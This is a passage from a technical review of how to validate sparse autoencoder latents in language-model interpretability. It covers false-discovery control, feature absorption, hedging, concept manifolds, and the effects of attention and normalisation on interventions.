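Both scores fell during training when the test ablated 500 latents, and SCR also fell for two of four SAEs at its standard setting of ten. These declines do not prove that the scores are flawed, because an SAE could get worse at separating concepts as its reconstruction improves. The synthetic data are stronger evidence against the scores. With ten latents ablated, TPP had almost no correlation with the accuracy of an SAE's directions (−0.03). The correlation was 0.42 when the test used features too rare for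 the dictionary to be expected to represent, although a valid measure should show none there. SCR's correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across modest variations of the synthetic data.

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. RAVEL scores varied very little between evaluations, yet the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions had to stay within 37 degrees of their random starting directions, scored as well as the trained SAE. Chanin could not test RAVEL against known features because RAVEL requires a real language model.

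### Controlling false discoveries

Even with a reliable measure, searching thousands of latents for an association with some label will produce false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the proportion of false positives with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each variable an artificial null. A latent's knockoff has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but is generated without using the labels.

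A single classifier receives all the latents and all the knockoffs. If β is a latent's weight in that classifier and β̃ is its knockoff's weight, the latent's score is

W = |β| − |β̃|

A latent with no information of its own about the label is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below q, one selects every latent with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

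(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar applied this to movie-review sentiment in Pythia 70M. The SAE had 32,768 latents, but the test covered only the 512 most active, on 4,096 sentences, because the method needs more examples than variables. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had equally strong negative scores, since 12/129 is just below 0.1.

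The guarantee assumes that the knockoffs reproduce the joint distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, which fits poorly because latents are often exactly zero and never negative, so the true share of false discoveries could exceed 10%. A latent can miss the threshold because its signal is weak or because another latent carries the same information, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal is too strong.

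The selected latents are associated with the sentiment of the text, but that is not evidence that the model uses them. Khera's test, which controls false discoveries among ablation effects, is a more direct way to check whether it does.

### A protocol in stages

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) combined several of these safeguards in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. They trained SAEs on PolarBERT, a transformer that reconstructs the directions of neutrinos from light pulses in the IceCube detector in Antarctica. The model summarises each event in a vector of 256 numbers, and the main dictionary had 1,024 latents. Physics has an advantage over language here because simulations provide the true direction of every particle, and researchers can use measurable quantities in place of written descriptions.

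The study used a million simulated events, divided into five separate sets for training the SAE, checking its reconstruction, finding candidate latents, validating them and intervening on them. The dictionary's settings were chosen without concept labels, and the pass criteria were fixed in advance.

A candidate latent first had to be associated with a concept, such as bright, low-noise events, on both the discovery set and the validation set. It then had to pass a selectivity test that compared events with and without the concept that were similar in five other respects, including total light and number of pulses. The best latent for bright, low-noise events had an AUC of 0.91 before this matching and 0.79 after it, so part of its apparent success came from correlated variables. When the whole process was repeated with four seeds, a similar latent appeared in all four runs and met the full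 criteria in three. A latent for noisy events passed only in the main dictionary.

Finally, they changed the validated latents and measured the effect on the predicted direction, using latents with similar activation frequency as controls. Removing the bright-clean latent increased the angular error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 for the controls. Replacing the whole vector with its average changed the predicted direction by 56 degrees. Substituting values from the opposite kind of event had no effect either. To check for redundancy, they removed a family of 194 latents that were more active on cleaner events, which had no effect in three of the four seeds. In the fourth, the change came from a latent that was important for reconstruction but did not meet the criteria for the concept.

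A latent that had failed the selectivity test mattered much more. It was active on most events and its average value rose with total light, but it did not reliably distinguish bright events from dim ones. Setting it to zero increased the error by 15 degrees on bright, clean events. Raising it above its natural value also made predictions worse, so the latent did not simply control brightness. The researchers would have missed this latent's effect if they had intervened only on latents with validated descriptions.

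Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a second output network on the same vectors to predict the size of the direction error, and this network did depend on the validated bright-clean latent. Whether a model "uses" a latent can therefore depend on which output is examined, even when the latent, its description and the activations are identical.

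## Concepts that occur together

In the neutrino study, correlated variables made one latent look more selective than it was. Concepts in language are often even more strongly correlated. For example, every snake is an animal, and the word "snake" always starts with S. Such correlations make latents harder to test. They also distort the dictionary, because merging concepts that occur together can lower an SAE's training loss.

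### Why a general latent has gaps

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction a and "snake" by a direction b, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation on the word "snake" is then a + b. If the dictionary has one latent along a and another along b, both have the value 1 on this word, so the total activity is 2. A single latent along (a + b)/√2 reproduces this activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty and a limit on the number of active latents therefore both favour the merged latent.

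To get this saving, the SAE has to keep the "starts with S" latent inactive on "snake", which a one-step encoder can easily do. The encoder computes the general latent as the activation's component along a minus its component along b, which gives 1 on other words that start with S and 0 on "snake". It computes the snake latent as √2 times the component along b, which gives 0 on the other words and 1.41 on "snake". The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the general latent now detects "starts with S, except snake", and the snake latent's direction contains a as well as b.

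Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. It arises when one concept implies another, as "snake" implies "starts with S". They trained an SAE on four synthetic features, and it recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only with a second, the SAE absorbed the second into the latent for the first but still recovered the other two.

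They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using first letters because the right answer is known for every word. One Gemma Scope latent detected words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", which the model can spell. A latent for "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the general latent's cosine. But its value was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

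The general latent's description still looks accurate because its top examples all start with S. Its recall is lower than the description implies, but only a test on many words that start with S would reveal this. Ablating the latent on "short" does nothing because its value there is already zero. Someone who stopped there might conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter of this word.

Ablating the "short" latent instead greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. Chanin and colleagues then removed the component of this latent's direction along the probe and repeated the ablation, which no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using first-letter information in the latent labeled "short".

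They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latents are completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect. The ablation used to measure that effect also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already copied the first letter to a later token. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues therefore replaced the ablation with a geometric criterion: the absorbing latent must supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. This works at every layer but doesn't show that the absorbed information affects the output.

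A low absorption score can also result from poor training. ReLU SAEs had little absorption in the first version of SAEBench, but they had the most of any design after Karvonen and colleagues improved the training method. The researchers attribute the earlier low scores to the many latents that were never active.

### Splitting and composition

As a dictionary grows, separate latents for algebra and geometry may replace a single latent for mathematics. This is called feature splitting. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words that start with a lowercase "l" and words that start with a capital "L".

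The saving is the same as in absorption. Let c be the direction for the letter L, and let u and v be the directions for upper and lower case, all of length 1 and at right angles. Every word that starts with L has a total activity of 2 with separate latents for c, u and v, but only 1.41 with latents along (c + u)/√2 and (c + v)/√2. These two latents have a cosine of 0.5, even though c, u and v are at right angles.

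Unlike absorption, splitting leaves no gaps, because the two latents together cover every word that starts with L. One can detect splitting by adding latents to a sparse probe one at a time. Chanin and colleagues counted an added latent as part of a split if it raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. They don't consider splitting a serious obstacle to interpretation, because the parts are easy to find. But an intervention has to change both latents to test the concept "starts with L".

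Sparsity can also favour merging concepts that are independent. If a model represents a red triangle as "red" plus "triangle", using one latent for the combination again gives a sparsity penalty of 1.41 instead of 2. Five colours and three shapes need eight latents if represented separately, but fifteen if each combination has its own. Merging is therefore most likely in a large dictionary and for common combinations. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, credit Till with pointing out that an SAE could create a "red triangle" feature this way.

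Some latents in real dictionaries seem to be composites. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a first one, and it broke an "Einstein" latent into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". But the second SAE relies on the same sparsity assumption as the first, so this doesn't show whether the network uses the parts or the whole. An intervention could help settle this. If the network handles colour separately from shape, then replacing the "red" part with "blue" should change its answers about colour in the same way for triangles, squares and circles.

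### Too few latents, or too few active ones

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call feature hedging. When an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, it can reduce its error by mixing some of one into the latent for the other.

For example, let "starts with S" occur alone in 30% of activations and together with "snake" in 10%, and let the SAE have only one latent. If the latent's direction is tilted by an angle θ from a towards b, the average squared error is

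0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

A latent that points exactly along a, the "starts with S" direction (θ = 0), leaves an error of 0.100. The error falls to its minimum of 0.070 when the latent is tilted about 17 degrees towards "snake". Training therefore favours a latent that is mostly "starts with S" with some "snake" mixed in. Chanin and colleagues found that a sparsity penalty didn't move this minimum. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one gains a negative component of the other.

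In a test for hedging in language models, 64 latents were added to a trained SAE and training continued. If the old latents contained traces of the concepts that the new ones represent, those traces should move out of them. The old directions did shift along the new ones, by more than they shifted along random directions. The effect was much larger in narrow dictionaries but was still present with 65,536 latents. In one case, the new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

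Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows, and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so changing the size alone can't remove both.

Mixing also occurs when the dictionary is large enough but too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made activations from 50 correlated features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. One with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features, but its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0. Comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity, as most papers on SAE designs do, would therefore have favored the incorrect dictionary.

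In a smaller test with five features, two active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct dictionary, but training with an L0 of 1.8 moved it away. Too high an L0 also led to mixed latents, though many others stayed correct. Lowering the L0 during training corrected the mixed latents, but raising an L0 that had started too low did not.

One suggested measure is the average absolute cosine between latents, which rises when many latents share traces of the same features. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose steeply when L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing worked best near the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they may contain latents that mix features.

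The 200 figure is less certain than the toy results. Chanin and colleagues had found that latents for first letters were most accurate at an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50–100 in the second half. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the same L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. They recommend using the cosine measure mainly to rule out clearly wrong values.

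Mixed latents are a particular problem for steering. If a "dog" latent contains traces of many correlated concepts, amplifying it amplifies all of them, possibly in combinations that never occur in text. A negative trace is worse, because the reverse of a feature's direction may not represent anything in the model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think this could partly explain why SAE steering has been disappointing, but they didn't test it.

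### Interventions on overlapping directions

Interventions can mislead even if every latent has exactly the right direction, because the model's own features may overlap. Suppose features f and g have unit-length directions with a cosine of 0.4. When both features have the value 1, the projection onto g's direction is 1.4, because f adds 0.4. Ablating f reduces this projection to 1. If a later layer uses the projection to read g, the ablation lowers that reading by 29%, and the experimenter may attribute an effect of g to f.

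Related concepts are likely to overlap in this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* treated interference between features mainly as noise that the network has to filter out. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that interference between correlated features can be useful, because when two features usually occur together, each strengthens the reading of the other. The paper suggests this could help explain why the directions of related words cluster in language models. An overlap between two SAE latents is therefore not necessarily an error.

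One can check whether the overlap is responsible by subtracting only the part of f that is at right angles to g, which in the example is f − 0.4g. The reading along g stays at 1.4, while the reading along f still falls by 0.84. If the output now changes much less, most of the original effect probably came through g. A latent with many close neighbours would need a separate check for each.

More data won't help if one concept never occurs without the other. No ordinary text contains the word "snake" without an initial S, just as no natural input distinguished h₁ from h₂ in the earlier example. The researcher then has to create the missing cases.

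### Examples that separate the concepts

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in only one property. A counterfactual prompt changes one concept while keeping a correlated concept fixed, even if the combination is rare in real text. A hard negative contains the correlated concept but not the one in the latent's description. Lamsiyah and colleagues count tests with hard negatives among the stronger kinds of evidence for a description.

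Such examples could show whether the Arabic-script latent responds to the script or to the language. Persian text, which uses a form of the Arabic script, is a hard negative for "Arabic language", and romanized Arabic (Arabic written in Latin letters) is a hard negative for "Arabic script". A latent that is active on the Persian text but not on the romanized Arabic responds to the script, while the reverse pattern means it responds to the language.

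SAEBench uses counterfactual data to test whether a dictionary separates gender from profession. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on short biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so it can rely on either gender or profession. They then test it on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses. Next, they ablate the latents that matter most to a gender probe and measure how much the classifier improves:

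score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

The best accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If the biased classifier scores 65% on the balanced set and the best one scores 95%, an ablation that raises the biased one to 80% closes half the gap, so the score is 0.5. This is the spurious correlation removal measure that Chanin recommended abandoning. His objection applies to the score, not to the balanced data. The female professors and male nurses in that data are needed to distinguish a classifier that learned profession from one that learned gender.

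Constructed examples can introduce unintended differences. Replacing "he" with "she" is a small edit, but rewriting a sentence in another alphabet also changes its length and how the model divides it into tokens. The right controls depend on the latent's description. As Lamsiyah and colleagues note, a latent for a grammatical category should respond the same way when the words change, while a latent for a particular word need not.

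### Concepts that are not single directions

Some correlated latents may be fragments of a single concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent some concepts as circles. Days of the week are the standard example. If Monday is day 0, day k has the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Moving forward by one day rotates the point by about 51 degrees. No single direction can represent the day, because its position on the circle requires two coordinates.

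An SAE can still reconstruct the circle by covering it with many latents. Four latents, in two opposite pairs, can represent every point exactly, with an average total activity of 1.27 on a circle of radius 1. Eight evenly spaced latents reduce this to 1.05, and 24 to 1.01. The sparsity penalty therefore falls slightly as more latents cover the circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) demonstrates this with SAEs of 4, 8 and 24 latents. The paper warns that an SAE may use extra latents to cover a manifold (a smooth shape, such as a curve or a surface) instead of learning rarer features.

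Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Priors in Time*. If an accurate SAE can use no more active latents than the manifold has dimensions, it must represent some neighbouring points with different sets of latents. The latents can then change abruptly where the activation changes only slightly.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found this kind of covering in SAEs trained on real activations, including those for days of the week. Each latent responded to one region of the manifold, neighbouring latents overlapped, and together they captured the shape. The latents may well pass a test of their descriptions, since "Monday" can accurately describe one of them, but no single latent shows that the days form a circle.

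Rotating the activation within the plane of the circle can test whether the model represents the days of the week with one circle or seven separate features. If the model uses the circle, a rotation of three steps, or 154 degrees, should make it treat Monday as Thursday and shift each of the other days by three. If the rotation doesn't have this effect, the circular arrangement may only reflect that adjacent days appear in similar texts. Ablating the Monday latent doesn't distinguish the two possibilities, because it could impair the model's handling of Monday in either case.

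### Correlation over time

Concepts also persist from one token to the next, since a story about a wedding is still about a wedding fifty words later. The SAE loss does not account for this persistence because it is a sum of separate terms, one for each token. Lubana and colleagues show that using such a sum amounts to assuming that the codes at different tokens are independent and that the number of active concepts follows the same distribution throughout a text.

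They found that neither assumption fits language models. The activations occupied more dimensions at later positions in a text, and the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in an activation. Some of that variance would be explained by chance, because 500 vectors can span up to 500 dimensions. But the activations had much more structure than artificial data whose statistics did not change over time.

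One long document about chess can supply hundreds of similar activations, so a thousand tokens from ten documents provide less evidence about a latent than a thousand independent tests would. Splitting the tokens at random between training and test data would put parts of the same document in both, so the data should be split by document.

Lubana and colleagues propose a different dictionary, the Temporal Feature Analyzer, which splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention mechanism estimates the predictable part from earlier tokens, and a standard SAE encodes what remains. On Gemma 2 2B activations for stories, web text and code, the analyzer explained 73–79% of the variance, about the same as a BatchTopK SAE. Its predictable part matched the slowly changing component of the activations more closely than standard SAEs did, with a similarity of 0.75 compared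 with 0.35–0.37.

Lubana and colleagues also tested it on minimal pairs, using 50 garden-path sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, all written by GPT-5. In the garden-path sentence "The old man the boat", readers first take "old man" as a noun phrase and then discover that "man" is the verb. Changing "old" to "sailors" removes the ambiguity. When the researchers compared the codes for the subject, verb and object, only the predictable part gave consistent similarities between the ambiguous and unambiguous versions. In their examples, the standard SAE codes grouped the words according to the misleading reading.

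The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the method builds the predictable part by averaging information from earlier tokens, which makes neighbouring codes similar by design. The comparison also concerns how the codes are arranged, not whether the model uses them to work out the sentence. The method still makes the independence assumption, but now about the novel part, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this could also be wrong.

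### What nested dictionaries fix

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-tested remedy for absorption. They add up the reconstruction errors of nested dictionaries:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and m takes several values up to the full size. Consider a first level that contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "snake" latent. If the general latent is inactive on "snake", this level's squared error is 2. If it is active with the value 1, the error is only 1. The loss therefore penalises the gap that absorption would create.

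*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Bussmann and colleagues used nesting to reduce the absorption score for first letters on Gemma 2 2B from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption and on RAVEL for the usual range of L0, and they were the only design in which absorption did not get worse with dictionary size. The advantage was clearest with 65,000 latents, and Karvonen and colleagues caution that it may shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries.

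The main drawback is more hedging. The first levels are very narrow dictionaries, so training favours mixing concepts that occur together, as it did for the single latent that tilted 17 degrees towards "snake". *HiPACE* (2026), a theoretical analysis of absorption, needs an extra assumption to conclude that the first latent will line up with the general concept.

Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging and absorption by giving the inner levels less weight. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so the right weight could make them cancel out. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, they used five levels and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger level. This improved sparse probing and reduced splitting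 compared with both standard Matryoshka SAEs and SAEs without nesting, and absorption stayed low. They don't expect one set of weights to suit every feature, because the right balance depends on how often the features occur together.

Nesting doesn't address circles or correlation over time. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines subspaces as well as single directions and extends the first-letter absorption test to families of related concepts.

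Matryoshka training is already widely used. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, the public collection for Gemma 3, were trained with a Matryoshka loss. General latents in these dictionaries should have fewer gaps than those in the original Gemma Scope, but anyone who steers with them should check for traces of more specific concepts.

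## Attention, normalisation and the residual stream

Even a dictionary that correlated concepts haven't distorted would be hard to validate in a transformer, because a latent's effect depends on the rest of the network. Attention combines latents from two tokens, normalisation rescales each latent by an amount that depends on the length of the whole activation, and the residual stream carries latents through many later layers, which can respond to an edit.

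### Why a latent has no fixed effect on attention

At each token, an attention head gives a score to that token and every earlier one:

s = xᵀWy

Here x is the normalised stream vector at the current token (the query side), y is the vector at the token it might read from (the key side), and W is a matrix of learned weights. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head copies information from each token in proportion to its weight.

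Replacing x and y with their SAE codes turns the score into a sum over pairs of latents:

s = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ vⱼ (dᵢᵀWdⱼ) + terms from the offsets and reconstruction errors

where uᵢ and vⱼ are the values of the latents at the two tokens. Suppose a query latent has the value 2, a key latent has the value 3, and the factor in brackets is 1. The pair adds 6 to the score, and ablating either latent removes all 6. If the key latent is inactive, ablating the query latent changes nothing. An ablation without effect on one prompt is therefore weak evidence about prompts with different earlier tokens.

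Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the stated colour, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one set of heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour was right, and another set when it was wrong. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the first set's attention scores and lowered the second set's, and "red" and "banana" did the reverse. The "banana" latents can therefore contribute to either answer, depending on the stated colour.

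To test this, they lowered a "yellow" latent and raised a "red" one, but only in the query inputs of these heads. The first set of heads attended less to "banana", the second set attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This edit tests the claim about attention more directly than ordinary steering, which would have changed everything that later layers read from the two latents.

### Saturated attention

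Gradients can badly underestimate what happens when a query or key changes. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by g. The weight on the higher-scoring token is

w = 1 / (1 + e^−g)

With a gap of 10, w is 0.99995. The slope is w(1 − w), or about 0.000045, so the gradient predicts that removing the gap would lower the weight by about 0.0005. The weight actually falls to 0.5, about 1,100 times the predicted change. Attention in this flat region of the curve is called saturated.

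Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that this problem led attribution to miss many important queries and keys in the language model Pythia-12B. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and using gradients only for the rest of the model. In the example, this gives the correct change of 0.5. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes. To check for other misses, they patch random groups of the components that the estimate ranked as unimportant.

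A newer method adds a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) applies this correction only to components whose diagnostic score suggests a poor estimate. On Gemma 2 2B, the method corrected 19% of components and reduced the median error by 30%. On Pythia-410M, it corrected 7% and reduced the error by 10%.

However, the second-order term would barely help with the 10-point gap. It raises the predicted change from 0.0005 to about 0.003, still far from 0.5. The method works better for moderately curved functions than for strongly saturated attention, where recomputing the softmax is safer.

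The same flat region can make an intervention misleadingly powerful. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight α becomes large only after the score changes by about ln(1/α), which is 10 for a weight of 0.000045. A patch along a learned direction can change the score this much even when swapping the whole activation between two prompts doesn't. In the paper's measurements, whole-activation patching kept 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. But for patches along learned directions, the part of the effect outside the intended route came largely from changes in attention weights. Repeating a patch with those weights frozen shows whether the direction works by redirecting attention.

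Gradients can still be useful for SAE latents despite saturation. In the ablations by Guo and colleagues, they usually predicted the correct sign of the effect. A single latent often changes an attention score only slightly, and it can affect the output without changing attention. The risk that saturation makes gradients misleading is greatest for claims about where a head attends.

### What frozen attention leaves out

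Holding the attention weights constant makes attention easy to trace, because each head's output is then a linear function of its input vectors. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) combined this with transcoders to make the whole graph for one input linear. Ameisen and colleagues used the same approach in their attribution graphs. The graphs therefore show what information moved between tokens, but not why the attention weights had the values they did.

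The simplest example is a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not how the model found that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph connects the letter "B" to the answer "B" without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

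Frozen attention also weakens the tests of these graphs. When attention is fixed in both the graph and the intervention, the direct effect of one latent on the next is nearly certain to match, because both calculations use the same fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues say their interventions really test the effects further along the chain. A confirmed direct connection is therefore little evidence that the model would respond the same way with its attention free to change.

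Kamath and colleagues filled part of this gap by listing the pairs of latents that contribute most to a head's score. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads seemed to attend to any name, and more specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed the latents for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the key inputs of about 3–10% of the model's heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts.

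An earlier step puts that information on the word "Sally". In that step, latents for first names on the query side match latents for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to latents that mark a correct answer. Weakening these latents on the text of option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. But reconstruction errors obscured how the model determined which option was correct.

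The method explains attention scores rather than attention weights, which also depend on competing tokens. A token with a score of 5 receives nearly all the attention if its only competitor scores 0, but less than 1% if the competitor scores 10. To explain a weight, one therefore has to examine the other tokens too, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They also left the role of word order for future work.

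### Dictionaries for attention layers

A dictionary trained on the output of an attention layer can show what the layer wrote. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal report on unfinished work, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found the latents of such dictionaries broadly interpretable, but less useful in attribution graphs than they had hoped. The latents often resembled ones already in the graph, or were easy to guess from it. They also couldn't explain why a head attended to a particular token.

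Another difficulty is that one behaviour may be spread over several heads, and one head may take part in several behaviours. To test this, Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders, in which each latent moves information between tokens using a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each latent to a single head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same error, which supports the idea that behaviours are spread over heads.

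They also found signs of spreading across layers. A dictionary trained jointly on the vectors that heads copy in layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active latents as two separate dictionaries. A simpler possible explanation is that both layers read from the residual stream, which retains much of the same information, so a shared dictionary can use one latent where separate dictionaries need one each.

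*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced whole attention layers with sparse ones. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replaced the 12 original heads of each layer, with 64 active per token. Each small head writes along only one direction. About 25% of the learned heads corresponded to behaviour spread over several original heads.

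The small heads scored significantly higher than SAEs in six of 24 interpretability comparisons and lower in three. Some also had precise roles in Llama 3.1 8B. On "36+62=", three heads carried information about the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4–6, and the third to numbers ending in 6–8, and only 36 fits all three.

However, interpretable heads are not necessarily faithful. Like transcoders, they are trained only to reproduce the original layer's output, so one has to test them by changing a query or key and comparing how the original and replacement layers respond.

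Single directions may also be the wrong unit for explaining where heads attend. Jermyn et al. tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of one query direction and one key direction, but struggled to match the originals with reasonably few active pairs. He et al. found that performance dropped when they reduced the number of query and key dimensions. These results could reflect poor training, but they are a reason to test subspaces as well as single latents. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents an interactive tool for examining heads directly.

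### How normalisation ties latents together

The normalisation before each layer divides the stream vector by its length, apart from a constant factor and some learned scaling. (LayerNorm, an older version, first subtracts the average coordinate.)

Suppose an activation has length 10, and we steer by adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The new length is √200, or about 14.1. After normalisation, everything in the original activation is 10/14.1, or about 0.71, of the size it would have been without steering.

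If this happens just before the final matrix, the original logits shrink by the same factor. A gap of 4 between the top two tokens becomes 2.8, and the odds in favour of the top token drop from 55:1 to 17:1. The steering vector can therefore make the model less confident even if its direction is unrelated to either token.

Larger doses mostly suppress other information:

| Length of the added vector | Steered component after normalisation (maximum 1) | Size of the original components, relative to before |
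|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

Doubling the dose from 20 to 40 increases the steered component by only 8% but nearly halves everything else. A change in behaviour that appears only at the larger dose may therefore result from suppressing other latents.

A gradient calculated before steering misses this suppression. The length of the activation is √(100 + s²), where s is the length of the added vector. Its slope is zero at s = 0, so the gradient predicts no change in the original components. It also predicts that the steered component will reach 1 at s = 10, but it reaches only 0.71. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory post about Gemma 2 2B, reports that gradient estimates worked for small sets of neurons but overestimated the effects of larger ones. The author attributes this to normalisation and interactions in later layers, without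 separating the two.

### Frozen factors and controls for length

Ablation has the opposite effect on length. For example, the activation (6, 8) has length 10, so its second coordinate is 0.8 after normalisation. If one latent accounts for the first coordinate and another for the second, ablating the first latent sets the first coordinate to zero and reduces the length to 8. The second coordinate is then 1 after normalisation, so the ablation has strengthened the second latent by 25%.

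If we freeze the normalisation factor at its original value, the second coordinate appears to stay at 0.8. Freezing helps us add up contributions in the unedited run, but the frozen calculation doesn't predict what an edit will do. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why their local replacement model predicted the directions of intervention effects much better than their sizes. They didn't isolate the cause, and reconstruction errors could also have contributed. Arora and colleagues avoid relying on frozen factors by running their final tests on the original model, where the normalisation factor can change after an edit.

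A norm-matched control helps separate the meaning of a steering direction from the effect of its length. Researchers add random vectors of the same length at the same place and compare the results. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so it shrinks the original components by about the same factor as in the example. If a "French" vector lowers arithmetic accuracy by 12 points and random vectors lower it by 10, most of the damage is not specific to French.

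Rescaling the steered activation to its original length doesn't remove the problem, because the original components would still be 0.71 of their former size and the next layer would receive the same normalised vector as without rescaling. A better check is to run the intervention twice, once with the normalisation factors recomputed and once with them fixed at their values from the unedited run. The difference between the two results measures how much of the effect depends on normalisation.

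In 2024 and 2025, researchers retrained versions of GPT-2 to work without LayerNorm, which offers another way to test whether normalisation causes attribution errors. In these models, the length of the stream vector no longer rescales each layer's input, so any remaining errors must have other causes, such as attention or the neurons' nonlinear functions. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because retraining can also change other parts of the computation.

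### Features that persist across layers

A vector written early to the residual stream remains there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has no preferred axes, so later layers can read the vector whatever its direction.

Suppose layer 3 writes a feature that lasts until layer 20. Separate SAEs on the stream after each of these layers could all have a latent for it. Eighteen latents with the same description would then be evidence of only one feature. An intervention also has to come early enough. Ablating the latent after layer 12 doesn't affect layers 4–12, which have already read the feature and may have written results computed from it elsewhere. This is why the first-letter ablations in Gemma 2 2B stopped working after layer 17, once attention had copied the letter to another token.

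A feature can persist in the stream and still become harder to read. Ameisen and colleagues observed that the stream's length grew exponentially from layer to layer in their 18-layer model, as Heimersheim and Turner had found in GPT-2 and other models. If a feature has length 1 in a stream of length 10, its size after normalisation is 0.1. If the rest of the stream grows to length 40 and the feature doesn't, its size falls to about 0.025. Heimersheim and Turner conjectured that this growth lets the model add new information without having to delete the old. Later layers must then amplify a feature to keep it readable.

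The growth also complicates comparisons between layers. Adding a vector of length 10 is a large edit in a stream of length 10 and a moderate one in a stream of length 40. Researchers should therefore report steering strengths relative to the length of the activation.

The shared residual stream also makes some latents look connected when they never interact. The weight between two latents in different layers is the dot product of the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. With millions of latents, many of these dot products are large even though the two latents are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found such unused connections even among the largest 0.0001% of positive weights.

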